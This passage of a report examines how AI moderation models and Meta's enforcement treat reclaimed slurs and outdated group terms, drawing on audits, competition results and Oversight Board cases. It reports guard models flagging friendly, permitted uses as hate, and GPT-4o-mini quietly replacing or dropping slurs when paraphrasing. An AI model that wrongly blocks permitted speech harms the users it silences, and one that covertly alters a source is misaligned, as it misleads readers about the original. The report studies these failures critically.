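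| LlamaGuard 3 | Safe or unsafe, with a category | Unsafe |
| WildGuard | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | Harmful |
| ShieldGemma | Probability that a text breaks a written policy | Above 0.5 |
| Perspective | Identity-attack score | Above 0.7 |

They then compared each system's labels with the annotators' majority vote. Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every system except Llama 3 (0.04) had a negative kappa.

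About 59% of the texts counted as reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would give an accuracy of 0.59. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed text, so its F1 for reclaimed use was 0. It also flagged most of the derogatory texts, and its accuracy was 0.37. Flagging every text would have given an accuracy of 0.41.

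LlamaGuard 3 has a documented rule against content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. A friendly greeting between members of a group does neither, yet LlamaGuard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates. It classified nearly all the content it flagged as "hate", whether the annotators had called the use reclaimed or derogatory.

Training a model specifically for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it was built on, while WildGuard did worse than WildChat. LlamaGuard 3 and Llama 3 performed almost the same. Most of these systems did better than Perspective, the service they might replace, which ranked near the bottom.

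### How ShieldGemma's score improved

The researchers also tested whether extra instructions would help. They added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation. The model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but most of that gain could have come from flagging less text overall.

In this audit, F1 measures how well a system finds reclaimed uses, so it rewards a system for leaving them up. The invented example below has 100 posts, 59 reclaimed and 41 derogatory, and a system that cannot tell them apart:

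| Setting | Reclaimed, left up | Derogatory, left up | F1 for reclaimed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 22 of 59 (37%) | 15 of 41 (37%) | 0.46 |
| Lenient | 41 of 59 (69%) | 28 of 41 (68%) | 0.64 |
| Flags nothing | 59 of 59 | 41 of 41 | 0.74 |

The lenient setting has a much higher F1, although the system still treats derogatory and reclaimed posts alike and misses 28 derogatory posts instead of 15. A system that flags nothing gets the highest F1, because most of the posts are reclaimed.

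The added statement had a similar effect on ShieldGemma, lowering its violation score by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed texts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A drop of 0.13 changes the label only if the original score was between 0.5 and 0.63, so the improvement came from texts near the threshold. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed texts, so lowering scores overall corrected many of those mistakes but made it more likely to miss real insults.

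The results differed by slur. For the n-word, scores fell by almost the same amount for reclaimed and derogatory texts (0.15 and 0.13). For the b-word, they fell slightly more for derogatory texts. Since the overall drop was about twice as large for reclaimed texts, the statement probably lowered f-word scores more for reclaimed texts than for derogatory ones, and may have improved the model's judgment of that slur.

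The other systems that accept instructions got a longer prompt with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat.

These changes can't be credited to the definitions alone, because the prompts also differed in other ways. The original prompt addressed the model as a content moderation assistant, while the longer one addressed it as an expert in sociolinguistics and told it to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had made the same assumption when they judged whether a use was reclaimed, so part of the improvement may have come from giving the models that assumption too.

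### Written reasons

In the audit, the written reasons for flagging posts often repeated words from the prompt, so they may not show a moderator why a model flagged a post. The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the longer prompt. When that prompt replaced the original, "reclamatory" became the most characteristic term in the reasons for labelling uses of the n-word derogatory. Words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "identity" and "camaraderie", also replaced more specific descriptions of the posts.

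With the original prompt, the models mentioned emoji, hashtags and affectionate wording. They also named LGBTQ people when explaining reclaimed uses of the f-word, but hardly ever named Black people when explaining reclaimed uses of the n-word until the prompt described use within a group. Some of these comparisons are based on very few answers. Gemma 2, for example, gave only three reasons for one of the n-word groups.

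Llama 3, WildChat and Gemma 2 gave essentially the same reasons each time the researchers repeated a question, so asking a model again didn't provide an independent check.

The reasons attributed to Omni-Moderation are puzzling because OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes a system that returns flags, categories and scores, and doesn't mention written reasons. The audit's appendix explains only that the text came through an "integrated configuration".

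One possible explanation is that the researchers asked a GPT model for an answer and requested moderation scores in the same call, which developers can do. The GPT model would then have produced the labels and reasons, and Omni-Moderation would only have added scores. That would also explain why the results reported for Omni-Moderation were so close to GPT-4o's, but the audit doesn't confirm that the researchers did this.

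Until somebody clears this up, the labels and reasons, and their improvement with a longer prompt, are weak evidence about OpenAI's moderation system. The audit's separate analysis of Omni-Moderation's scores is more useful. Many reclaimed texts had raised harassment and hate scores, and many derogatory uses of the b-word had near-zero hate scores.

### How reliable are the labels?

The low kappas also reflect disagreement among the annotators. To get two labels, the audit combined the two kinds of reclamation in the original dataset and treated "neither" as derogatory. But "neither" can describe a harmless use, such as a post that uses the f-word to mean cigarettes. If most annotators chose "neither" for such a post, a system that left it up would count as wrong.

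Chance and colleagues found little agreement among annotators once both kinds of reclamation shared one label. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.211 for the b-word, 0.096 for the f-word and −0.025 for the n-word. Annotators were unanimous on only 11% to 13% of posts.

The majority vote on the n-word is therefore a very unreliable standard, and a model that agreed perfectly with one panel of annotators could agree with another only about as often as chance. The audit concludes that language models fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities. That may be true, and Perspective's high scores for the n-word also suggest it, but the near-zero kappas can't establish it.

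The annotators' views on whether to report a post by a group member would have suited this purpose better. They didn't agree closely on that question either, but it is much more like the one a moderation system has to decide.

Of the 300 texts, 146 came directly from Twitter and 141 came from DynaHate, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool a classifier. DynaHate supplied 65 of the 100 b-word texts but only 32 of the f-word texts. Some of the difference between slurs may therefore come from the kind of text rather than the word.

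Treating every flag as the label "derogatory" causes further errors. A guard model would be right to flag a post that uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way but threatens somebody in the next sentence. WildGuard is at a further disadvantage because its developers built it to recognise harmful requests to chatbots rather than tweets. The audit acknowledges that its results don't show how well WildGuard does its intended job, but they are still a good reason not to use it to moderate social media.

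### What about newer models?

The audit appeared in late 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small. The age of Omni-Moderation is less certain because the researchers used the version labelled "latest", and OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind that name. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes a version from September 2024.

Platforms had newer moderation models available by the time the audit came out. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a new model with seven others, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, which apply a policy from the prompt, and Qwen3Guard, which has a built-in policy. The audit tested none of these models, so its figures don't measure their performance.

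There seems to be no published test of the leading 2026 models on reclaimed slurs. The MultiPRIDE competition offers the nearest evidence. Torres-León, Cardoso-Moreno and colleagues (2026) entered a system that combined Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, with a database of reclaimed terms and a search for similar examples. Ferrando and colleagues report these macro F1 scores for the version that used only the text of each post:

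| Language | System with Claude 4.5 Haiku | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Italian | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The system won the English task but finished near the bottom in Italian. The baselines were much smaller models that the organisers had trained on the competition's own posts, so a newer language model with background information was not reliably better than an older method with good training examples. The annotators had also agreed least about the English posts, so a low score there may reflect problems with the labels as much as with the system.

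Some failures of older models will probably become less common. Gligorić and colleagues already found that GPT-4 handles counterspeech better than older classifiers do. Recognising that a writer is condemning a quotation depends mostly on reading the whole text, which newer models should do better.

A better model still can't supply facts that are missing from the prompt. If it receives only the text, it has to treat identical posts by a group member and an outsider alike, just as a classifier does.

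### Old documents and softened language

Libraries and historians can also use language models to transcribe, translate or summarise old documents. A model that avoids offensive words could damage the record without removing anything.

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, measured how GPT-4o-mini changes offensive language when it paraphrases. They collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions, then asked the model to paraphrase each one three times without telling it to make the language more polite.

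Linguists rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases on a four-step scale: formal, informal, derogatory and taboo. They didn't know which sentences were paraphrases. On average, paraphrasing moved derogatory sentences 0.87 steps towards formal language, and taboo sentences 1.7 steps.

In one example, a question about HIV began "Hey," followed by the f-slur. Two of the three paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual", and the third dropped it. The original looks like a letter to the gay advice columnist Dan Savage, who for years had readers open with that greeting. If so, the model removed a reclaimed use of the slur and the joke Savage shared with his readers.

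GPT-4o-mini refused only 232 of 70,041 requests, or about one in 300. Softening was much more common, and it is harder to notice than a refusal because someone who reads "individual" has no reason to suspect that the original contained a slur.

This doesn't show that models alter quotations when they transcribe documents. The model was asked to paraphrase, which requires new wording, and the sentences came from the modern web. It was also a small model from 2024. The averages combine hundreds of expressions, so they don't show how the model treated outdated terms.

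*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) examined a related problem with facts by asking language models about 500 disputed historical events in 45 countries. With neutral prompts, 10.6% to 31.6% of the answers favoured a revisionist account, depending on the model. The most common fault was leaving out or softening unpleasant facts, and short formats such as social posts and museum labels made revisionist answers more likely. These rates don't apply to transcription, because the models were answering from what they had learned in training rather than copying a document.

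How much a model may change the wording of a source depends on the task. A summary of the 1900 notice "The colored school opens on Monday" could reasonably refer to a school for Black children, but a transcription has to keep "colored", because the wording is part of the evidence and a historian may need to search for it.

An archive could test a model for these mistakes before using it. Staff would need a few hundred pages that people have already transcribed, some with outdated terms and some with slurs. They could ask the model to transcribe each page exactly, then count refusals, omissions and substitutions separately. They could also include pages without group terms to estimate how many errors were ordinary reading mistakes.

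### How do language models treat "colored"?

The audit, MultiPRIDE and *SLAyiNG* don't test "colored" as a name for Black people, so they don't directly show how language models treat it. Their results for slurs are a poor substitute, because a model that flags a friendly use of the n-word might not flag the NAACP's full name, which appears in many news stories and history books.

A moderation team could test a model with the example sentences used throughout this report, changing one thing at a time:

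| Change | What a different verdict would suggest |
|---|---|
| Replace "colored" with "Black" in "We don't want colored people on this street" | The model relied on the outdated term to recognise the attack |
| Ask whether the NAACP sentence "contains an offensive term", then whether it "attacks people" | The wording of the policy caused the problem |
| Date "The colored school opens on Monday" to 1900, then to 2026 | The model takes the date into account |
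| Add that the author of "I'm Coloured, from Cape Town" is South African, then that the author is American | The model takes the speaker into account |

Under a policy against attacks, the hostile sentence should be a violation with either word, and the NAACP sentence should be allowed. A present-day notice about "the colored school" might deserve further review that the notice from 1900 doesn't need. The author's nationality could change how a reader understands "Coloured", but the sentence attacks nobody in either case. The team should repeat the test with many sentences of each kind, because a model could get these few right by luck.

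## Platform rules, exceptions and appeals

A reviewer or language model that recognises a friendly use of a slur still needs a rule that allows it. Meta bans words that inherently exclude and intimidate people, often because of their ties to past discrimination and violence. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy makes exceptions for people who repeat a slur to condemn or report on it, and for people who use one about themselves or in an empowering way. These exceptions apply only if the speaker's intention is clear; otherwise, Meta may remove the post.

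In 2022 the policy required people "to clearly indicate their intent". The Oversight Board had objected that users shouldn't have to state their intent when the context makes it obvious. The current wording is closer to the Board's view.

The ban covers describing people with slurs as well as attacking them, so even a neutral description breaks the rule if it contains a listed word and no exception applies. Meta explains how it makes its slur lists but doesn't publish the words, so outsiders can't check whether "colored" is on one. The policy and Meta's guidance on slur lists suggest these results for the five example sentences:

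| Sentence | If "colored" is not listed | If "colored" is listed |
|---|---|---|
| (A) NAACP membership | Allowed | No exception clearly fits |
| (B) Segregation sign | Allowed | Allowed as reporting or discussing the word |
| (C) "I'm Coloured, from Cape Town" | Allowed | Allowed as self-reference |
| (D) "We don't want colored people on this street" | Probably removed as a call for exclusion | Removed |
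| (E) Colored pencils | Allowed | Allowed as another meaning |

Listing the word would therefore put A at risk and do little to catch D, which the separate ban on calls for exclusion probably already covers.

Meta has no category for outdated terms. It came closest to discussing one in the dispute over the Polish word "murzyn", which split the Oversight Board. The minority wanted evidence that a word's use "has been and continues to be intrinsic" to discrimination or violence before Meta treats it as a slur. "Colored" would probably fail that test, since the segregation laws that used it are gone. The majority gave particular weight to how the people described by a word see it today, which would make "colored" easier to list as a slur.

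### Other platforms' rules

On X and YouTube, the purpose of a post matters more. As of 2025, X prohibited targeting people with repeated slurs meant to degrade them, and YouTube prohibited slurs that promote hatred. A neutral sentence containing "colored" would break neither rule, even if a moderator considered the word a slur.

The platforms' exceptions also differ. Under the policy X inherited from Twitter, it wasn't abusive for members of a group to call each other by a slur to reclaim it, if they consented. That exception suits two friends joking better than a historian, who is better covered by YouTube's exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. Snapchat's short rule, which Karg tested, leaves moderators to work out such cases themselves.

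None of these policies has a separate provision for terms that are outdated but not slurs. This gap causes fewer problems where a rule requires hostility than at Meta, where using a listed word can be enough to break the rule.

### Five reviews of one post

In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the user did not "condone or encourage the use of these words" and wanted to reclaim their power. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes what happened next:

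| Review | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report for nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| 2 | A report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | The user's appeal | Restored |
| 4 | A report for hate speech | Removed |
| 5 | The user's second appeal | Removal upheld |

All the reviewers were fluent in Arabic, but three of the five decisions were wrong. Meta couldn't explain the mistakes because its reviewers don't record their reasons. The reviewers' internal guidance was available only in English, and the Board recommended translating it.

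Meta restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to review it. Such a system favours users whose posts Meta's staff are likely to see. The Board thought staff were much less likely to notice a wrongly removed post if it wasn't in English or came from a group with few members at Meta.

After the Board took the case, Meta audited one of the words and removed it from the Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. This makes sense if the word is an insult in one region but not another, but users could not see either list.

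### The same mistake in 2025 and 2026

The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) concerns a queer, trans performer who posted a video of their drag show in May 2024. In the caption, they thanked supporters and described themselves with a form of the f-slur. Meta removed the post, then restored it after the Board asked about it. The performer had told the Board that the post helped them get bookings, so they could lose work as well as an audience if a post was wrongly removed.

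Meta rewrote its hate-speech policy in January 2025 but kept the exceptions for self-reference and positive use. That September, a Brazilian user posted nine images about older lesbians whose relationships people had passed off as "very close friendships". Two images contained a Brazilian slur for lesbians that the user was reclaiming. One of those two said roughly that every lesbian is powerful, according to The Advocate's translation.

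The image in the appeal contained no slur. According to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (April 2026), Meta eventually accepted that the word appeared only in other images in the series and that the whole series used it positively. The Board compared the case with an earlier one from Argentina, in which the review system hadn't shown moderators the full set of images. If that happened here, better training in reclaimed language would not have prevented the mistake, because the reviewer would not have seen the context.

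In June 2026 the Oversight Board published five more cases together. Users had made the posts between April and November 2025, and only one was in English. In each case Meta reversed its decision after the Board asked about it:

| Country | Post | Why Meta restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | A drag performer describes themselves with a local f-slur | The word refers to the speaker |
| Germany | A Turkish speaker in Berlin uses a Turkish f-slur about themselves | The word refers to the speaker |
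| Ecuador | A user calls a friend "my cholo" | People in Ecuador often use the word affectionately |
| United States | A white rapper answers a Black rapper's lyrics, replacing the n-word with a slur for white people | The rappers use first-person phrases such as "one of my" before the slur |
| India | A video tells the story of Udaiya Chamar | The caption presents the word as part of a history |

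Meta's explanations rely on the posts themselves and on local usage, not on a profile biography or proof of who the user is, so the company could have reached the same conclusions without collecting information about anyone's identity. The Ecuadorian comment did require local knowledge, because "cholo" has been an insult for Indigenous people and people of mixed ancestry from poorer backgrounds, and the word alone doesn't show that a friend means it fondly.

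### Udaiya Chamar

Udaiya Chamar was a nineteenth-century revolutionary who resisted British rule in India. The Facebook user told Chamar's story in Hindi and called him "the first fear of the British rule" in the caption. The caste name "Chamar" has also been used as a slur against Dalits, the communities that India's caste system treated as untouchable, but many Dalits have reclaimed it over the past decade. The user told the Board that mainstream history had often left out Dalit heroes.

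There are three good reasons to allow this video. "Chamar" is part of a man's name, the video is about history, and Dalits now use the word with pride. Each reason would protect a different set of posts. A rule for proper names would let anyone name the man, even a historian with a low opinion of him. A rule for historical discussion would protect a teacher of any caste who explains how people used the word as an insult. A rule for reclaimed use would protect a Dalit who writes "proud Chamar" without mentioning history.

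Meta restored the video mainly because, it said, people sometimes use "Chamar" to raise awareness of Dalits' past struggles, and the caption supported this reading. This reasoning gives the caption too much weight. The sentence "Udaiya Chamar lived in the nineteenth century" doesn't praise anyone or raise much awareness, but writers still need the word because it is part of his name.

The history exception is also hard for users to find. In its account of the Oversight Board decision, Meta lists "highlighting historical realities and fostering understanding" among the permitted uses of slurs, but the *Hateful Conduct* policy doesn't mention this use. The Board has recommended that each of Meta's policies include a section listing its exceptions. Meta was still assessing the recommendation when it reported on its progress in the second half of 2025.

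The case is weak evidence of how Meta treats "colored", because "chamar" is a slur with a reclaimed use. But a system that removed the NAACP's name would be making the same mistake, and an exception for proper names would prevent both errors.

### Selected appeals have no error rate

These Board decisions cover eight wrongly removed posts across four years, in at least six languages. They show that Meta keeps making the same kind of mistake, but not how often, because they don't give the total number of reclaimed uses it reviewed in that time. With only these eight errors, Meta's error rate would be 0.8% if it had reviewed 1,000 reclaimed uses and 50% if it had reviewed 16.

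The 2025 and 2026 decisions are also summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so the set contains no correct removals. It also omits mistakes that users never appealed, and would omit attacks that Meta left up because a reviewer mistook them for reclaimed use.

### From automatic removal to newer AI

In January 2025, Meta began to focus its automatic detection on illegal and severe violations and to rely more on user reports for the rest. It estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 had been mistakes. Meta told the Board that hateful conduct was among the areas that moved towards user reports.

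This should help people who joke among friends, who are unlikely to report each other, but it gives less protection to public accounts with enemies. The owner of the Arabic account said that homophobic trolls reported its posts in large numbers, and a single hate speech report was enough to get the restored post removed again. Automatic removal of listed slurs also continued in some places. Meta's software removed the Kenyan comment containing "tugeges" in February 2025, and all five posts in the June 2026 decision date from after the change.

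Meta then turned to newer AI systems. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, published in March, Meta (2026) reported that in early tests these systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said they could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and could adapt to slang, emoji and "niche subcultures". Recognising reclaimed slurs requires these abilities, but the published tests covered scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, so they don't measure how well the systems recognise reclaimed slurs.

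By November, some Meta employees were describing serious problems in interviews with the Guardian, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that users found it harder to get a mistake corrected. The employees were unnamed, some of their colleagues had lost their jobs, and their accounts include no error counts. However, the accounts fit the Board's cases, most of which were in languages other than English.

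Staff cuts could also make slur lists less accurate, since regional teams collect the evidence for each entry. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the digital-rights network APC, reports that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included jobs on its integrity teams. APC argues that users in the Global South will suffer most.

Meta rejected the criticism. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average, and found 10% more violations.

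### What an average can hide

A system can make fewer mistakes overall and still get worse at exceptions, because posts that qualify for one are a small part of what it reviews. In this invented example, people and an AI system each review 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 contain a slur that an exception allows:

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 posts covered by an exception | 500 | 800 | +60% |
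| 99,000 other posts | 9,500 | 7,900 | −17% |
| All posts | 10,000 | 8,700 | −13% |

The AI system in this example has the 13% advantage Meta reported, but it wrongly removes 80% of the posts that an exception protects. The real systems may be better than people at exceptions too. Meta's average is consistent with either result, and the company's statement included no breakdown by language or policy.

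Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. This figure is even less informative here because the total includes hundreds of billions of posts and comments in a quarter, most of which nobody would think of removing. For every hundred billion posts and comments, 0.1% would be 100 million mistakes.

Precision is more useful, and it has risen on Instagram. Social Media Today quotes Meta's figure of more than 87% for the third quarter of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was around 92%. Meta estimates precision by checking a sample of the posts it has acted on. If the checkers misread an exception in the same way as the original reviewer, they will count a wrongful removal as correct. This could easily happen, since three of five fluent reviewers made the same mistake with the Arabic post.

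### Letting users explain

The Board has recommended letting users say in an appeal that their post falls under an exception. Meta partly meets this recommendation by letting users add context when they appeal, although it hasn't told the Board which languages and markets have the feature. A short explanation can give a reviewer missing information, such as the name of a song or the fact that two people are friends.

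But the Arabic post already contained a clear explanation, and reviewers removed it twice. An appeal form will help only if reviewers have to consider what the user wrote. Meta could require them to choose a reason for rejecting the user's explanation, which would also give the company the records it lacked in 2022. The form should ask how the person used the word, with answers such as "I was quoting someone" or "I was talking about myself". Asking whether the user is gay would raise the same privacy problems as identity checks.

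The Board also wants human reviewers to handle these appeals first. Meta says it is still assessing whether that is feasible. One difficulty is that anyone can claim an exception. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 appeals, of which 200 have a valid claim. If one in ten of the other users also claims an exception, the priority queue will hold 1,180 appeals, and about five in six of the claims will be wrong. Priority review could still be worthwhile, because reviewers would have far fewer than 10,000 appeals to check.

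The Kenyan and Arabic appeals show that a faster review isn't necessarily better, because the reviewer needs to know how the word is used locally. Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025) describes a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to moderators likely to understand it. Extending this system to other languages would improve decisions about reclaimed slurs more than speed alone, but Meta would need to keep enough moderators who speak those languages.

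### A warning before posting

A platform could also warn users before they post. If its software finds a listed word, it could tell the user that the post might break the rules and ask them to add context. The warning would not remove the post or give the user a strike, and it might have led the Brazilian user to repeat the explanation on each image. The Board recommended something similar in the Kenyan case.

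A Dalit user who sees a warning every time they type their own surname will reasonably take it as an insult. People may also learn to avoid a harmless word, and attackers can use the warnings to find spellings that the software misses. Platforms should therefore measure how many acceptable posts people abandon after a warning, as well as how many abusive ones.

Warnings could work for outdated terms in limited cases. Someone who unknowingly uses an outdated term, such as "colored people" for people today, might be glad to learn that many readers find it offensive. The notice should be advice, with no threat of removal, and it shouldn't appear for names, quotations or phrases like "colored pencils".

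### Error rates by language

In September 2024 the Board recommended that Meta publish accuracy data for its human and automated enforcement against hate speech, comparable across languages or regions. Meta first offered to share global data with the Board in confidence, then postponed its assessment until it finished changing how it enforces its rules. It has since launched a first version of a new measurement system but had shared no results by June 2026. The recommendation was one of 73 from the Board still in progress in May.

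Error rates by language would show whether users who write in Turkish or Hindi face more mistakes than those who write in English. A single rate for each language could still hide errors on reclaimed slurs, so Meta would need to measure exceptions separately. In 2022 it told the Board that it couldn't easily identify a sample of posts covered by exceptions. But it could start with the posts it removes for containing a listed slur. By checking 400 randomly chosen removals for one word, Meta could estimate the share of mistakes to within about five percentage points.

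The people checking those posts would probably often disagree, because Chance and colleagues found low agreement among members of targeted groups. Meta should publish the level of agreement with each rate. It should also sample posts that contain a listed word and stayed up, because a platform could otherwise improve its figures by leaving more attacks online. Meta has declined a related request to track how common hateful conduct is against each protected group, according to the update that describes its Arabic system.

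Publishing a rate should come first because it would let outsiders check whether the other remedies work, although it doesn't restore anyone's post.

### Labels from the community

Bluesky lets independent groups run services that label posts or accounts. Users who subscribe to a service choose whether to hide labelled posts, see a warning first or ignore the label. Blacksky, a community for Black users founded by Rudy Fraser, runs its own feeds and a moderation service that deals with anti-Black abuse.

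Moderators from the community are more likely to recognise a friendly use of the n-word or a hostile use of a word that outsiders think harmless. A mistaken label also does less damage than a removal, since the post remains available to everyone else. People also choose their labellers, so Black users who disagree about the n-word don't all have to accept the same rule.

Community labels can't replace a platform's own rules. People who haven't subscribed to the labels still see an attack, and a label from Blacksky can't restore a post that Bluesky has removed from its app. The people who receive the abuse also have to read it to label it, and a platform that relies on their judgment should pay them for this work. Facebook and Instagram have no equivalent, but Meta could give such groups a formal role in checking its slur lists and its samples of removed posts.

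### The case for strict rules

The simplest alternative is to ban listed slurs regardless of who uses them or why. Meta already does this in advertising, where it forbids slurs "in any context", including contexts its ordinary rules allow.

A strict rule is fast, because software can apply it without working out what anyone meant. That matters during an outbreak of ethnic violence, when waiting a day for a reviewer could be dangerous. It is also harder to exploit, because an attacker would gain nothing by adding quotation marks or claiming to belong to the group. Exceptions can also make software more lenient towards real insults, as happened with ShieldGemma in the *Policy Over Purpose* audit. And a strict rule treats identical posts the same way, whereas Meta's reviewers changed their minds about the Arabic post three times.

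Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, said in the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* (2025) that no rule could capture all the ways people use the same word, and that the Board would still presume "a good and reasonable use of it".

Consistency has limited value if the consistent answer is wrong. Under a strict rule, all five reviewers would have agreed to remove the Arabic post. Users could predict what the rule would remove only if they could see the list. Most of the burden would fall on the people the rule is supposed to protect, because they have the most reason to quote, discuss and reclaim the words that others use against them.

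Strict rules make more sense in advertising, because an advertiser has time to change the wording and the platform is selling access to people who didn't ask to see the message. But a strict rule could stop a Dalit publisher from advertising a biography of Udaiya Chamar, so it needs an exception for names. A platform might also apply a strict rule to slurs in unsolicited messages between accounts with no previous contact, where the sender is unlikely to mean the word affectionately and the recipient can't easily avoid it.

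For "colored", a strict ban would catch some taunts that other rules miss. It would also forbid people to write the NAACP's full name.
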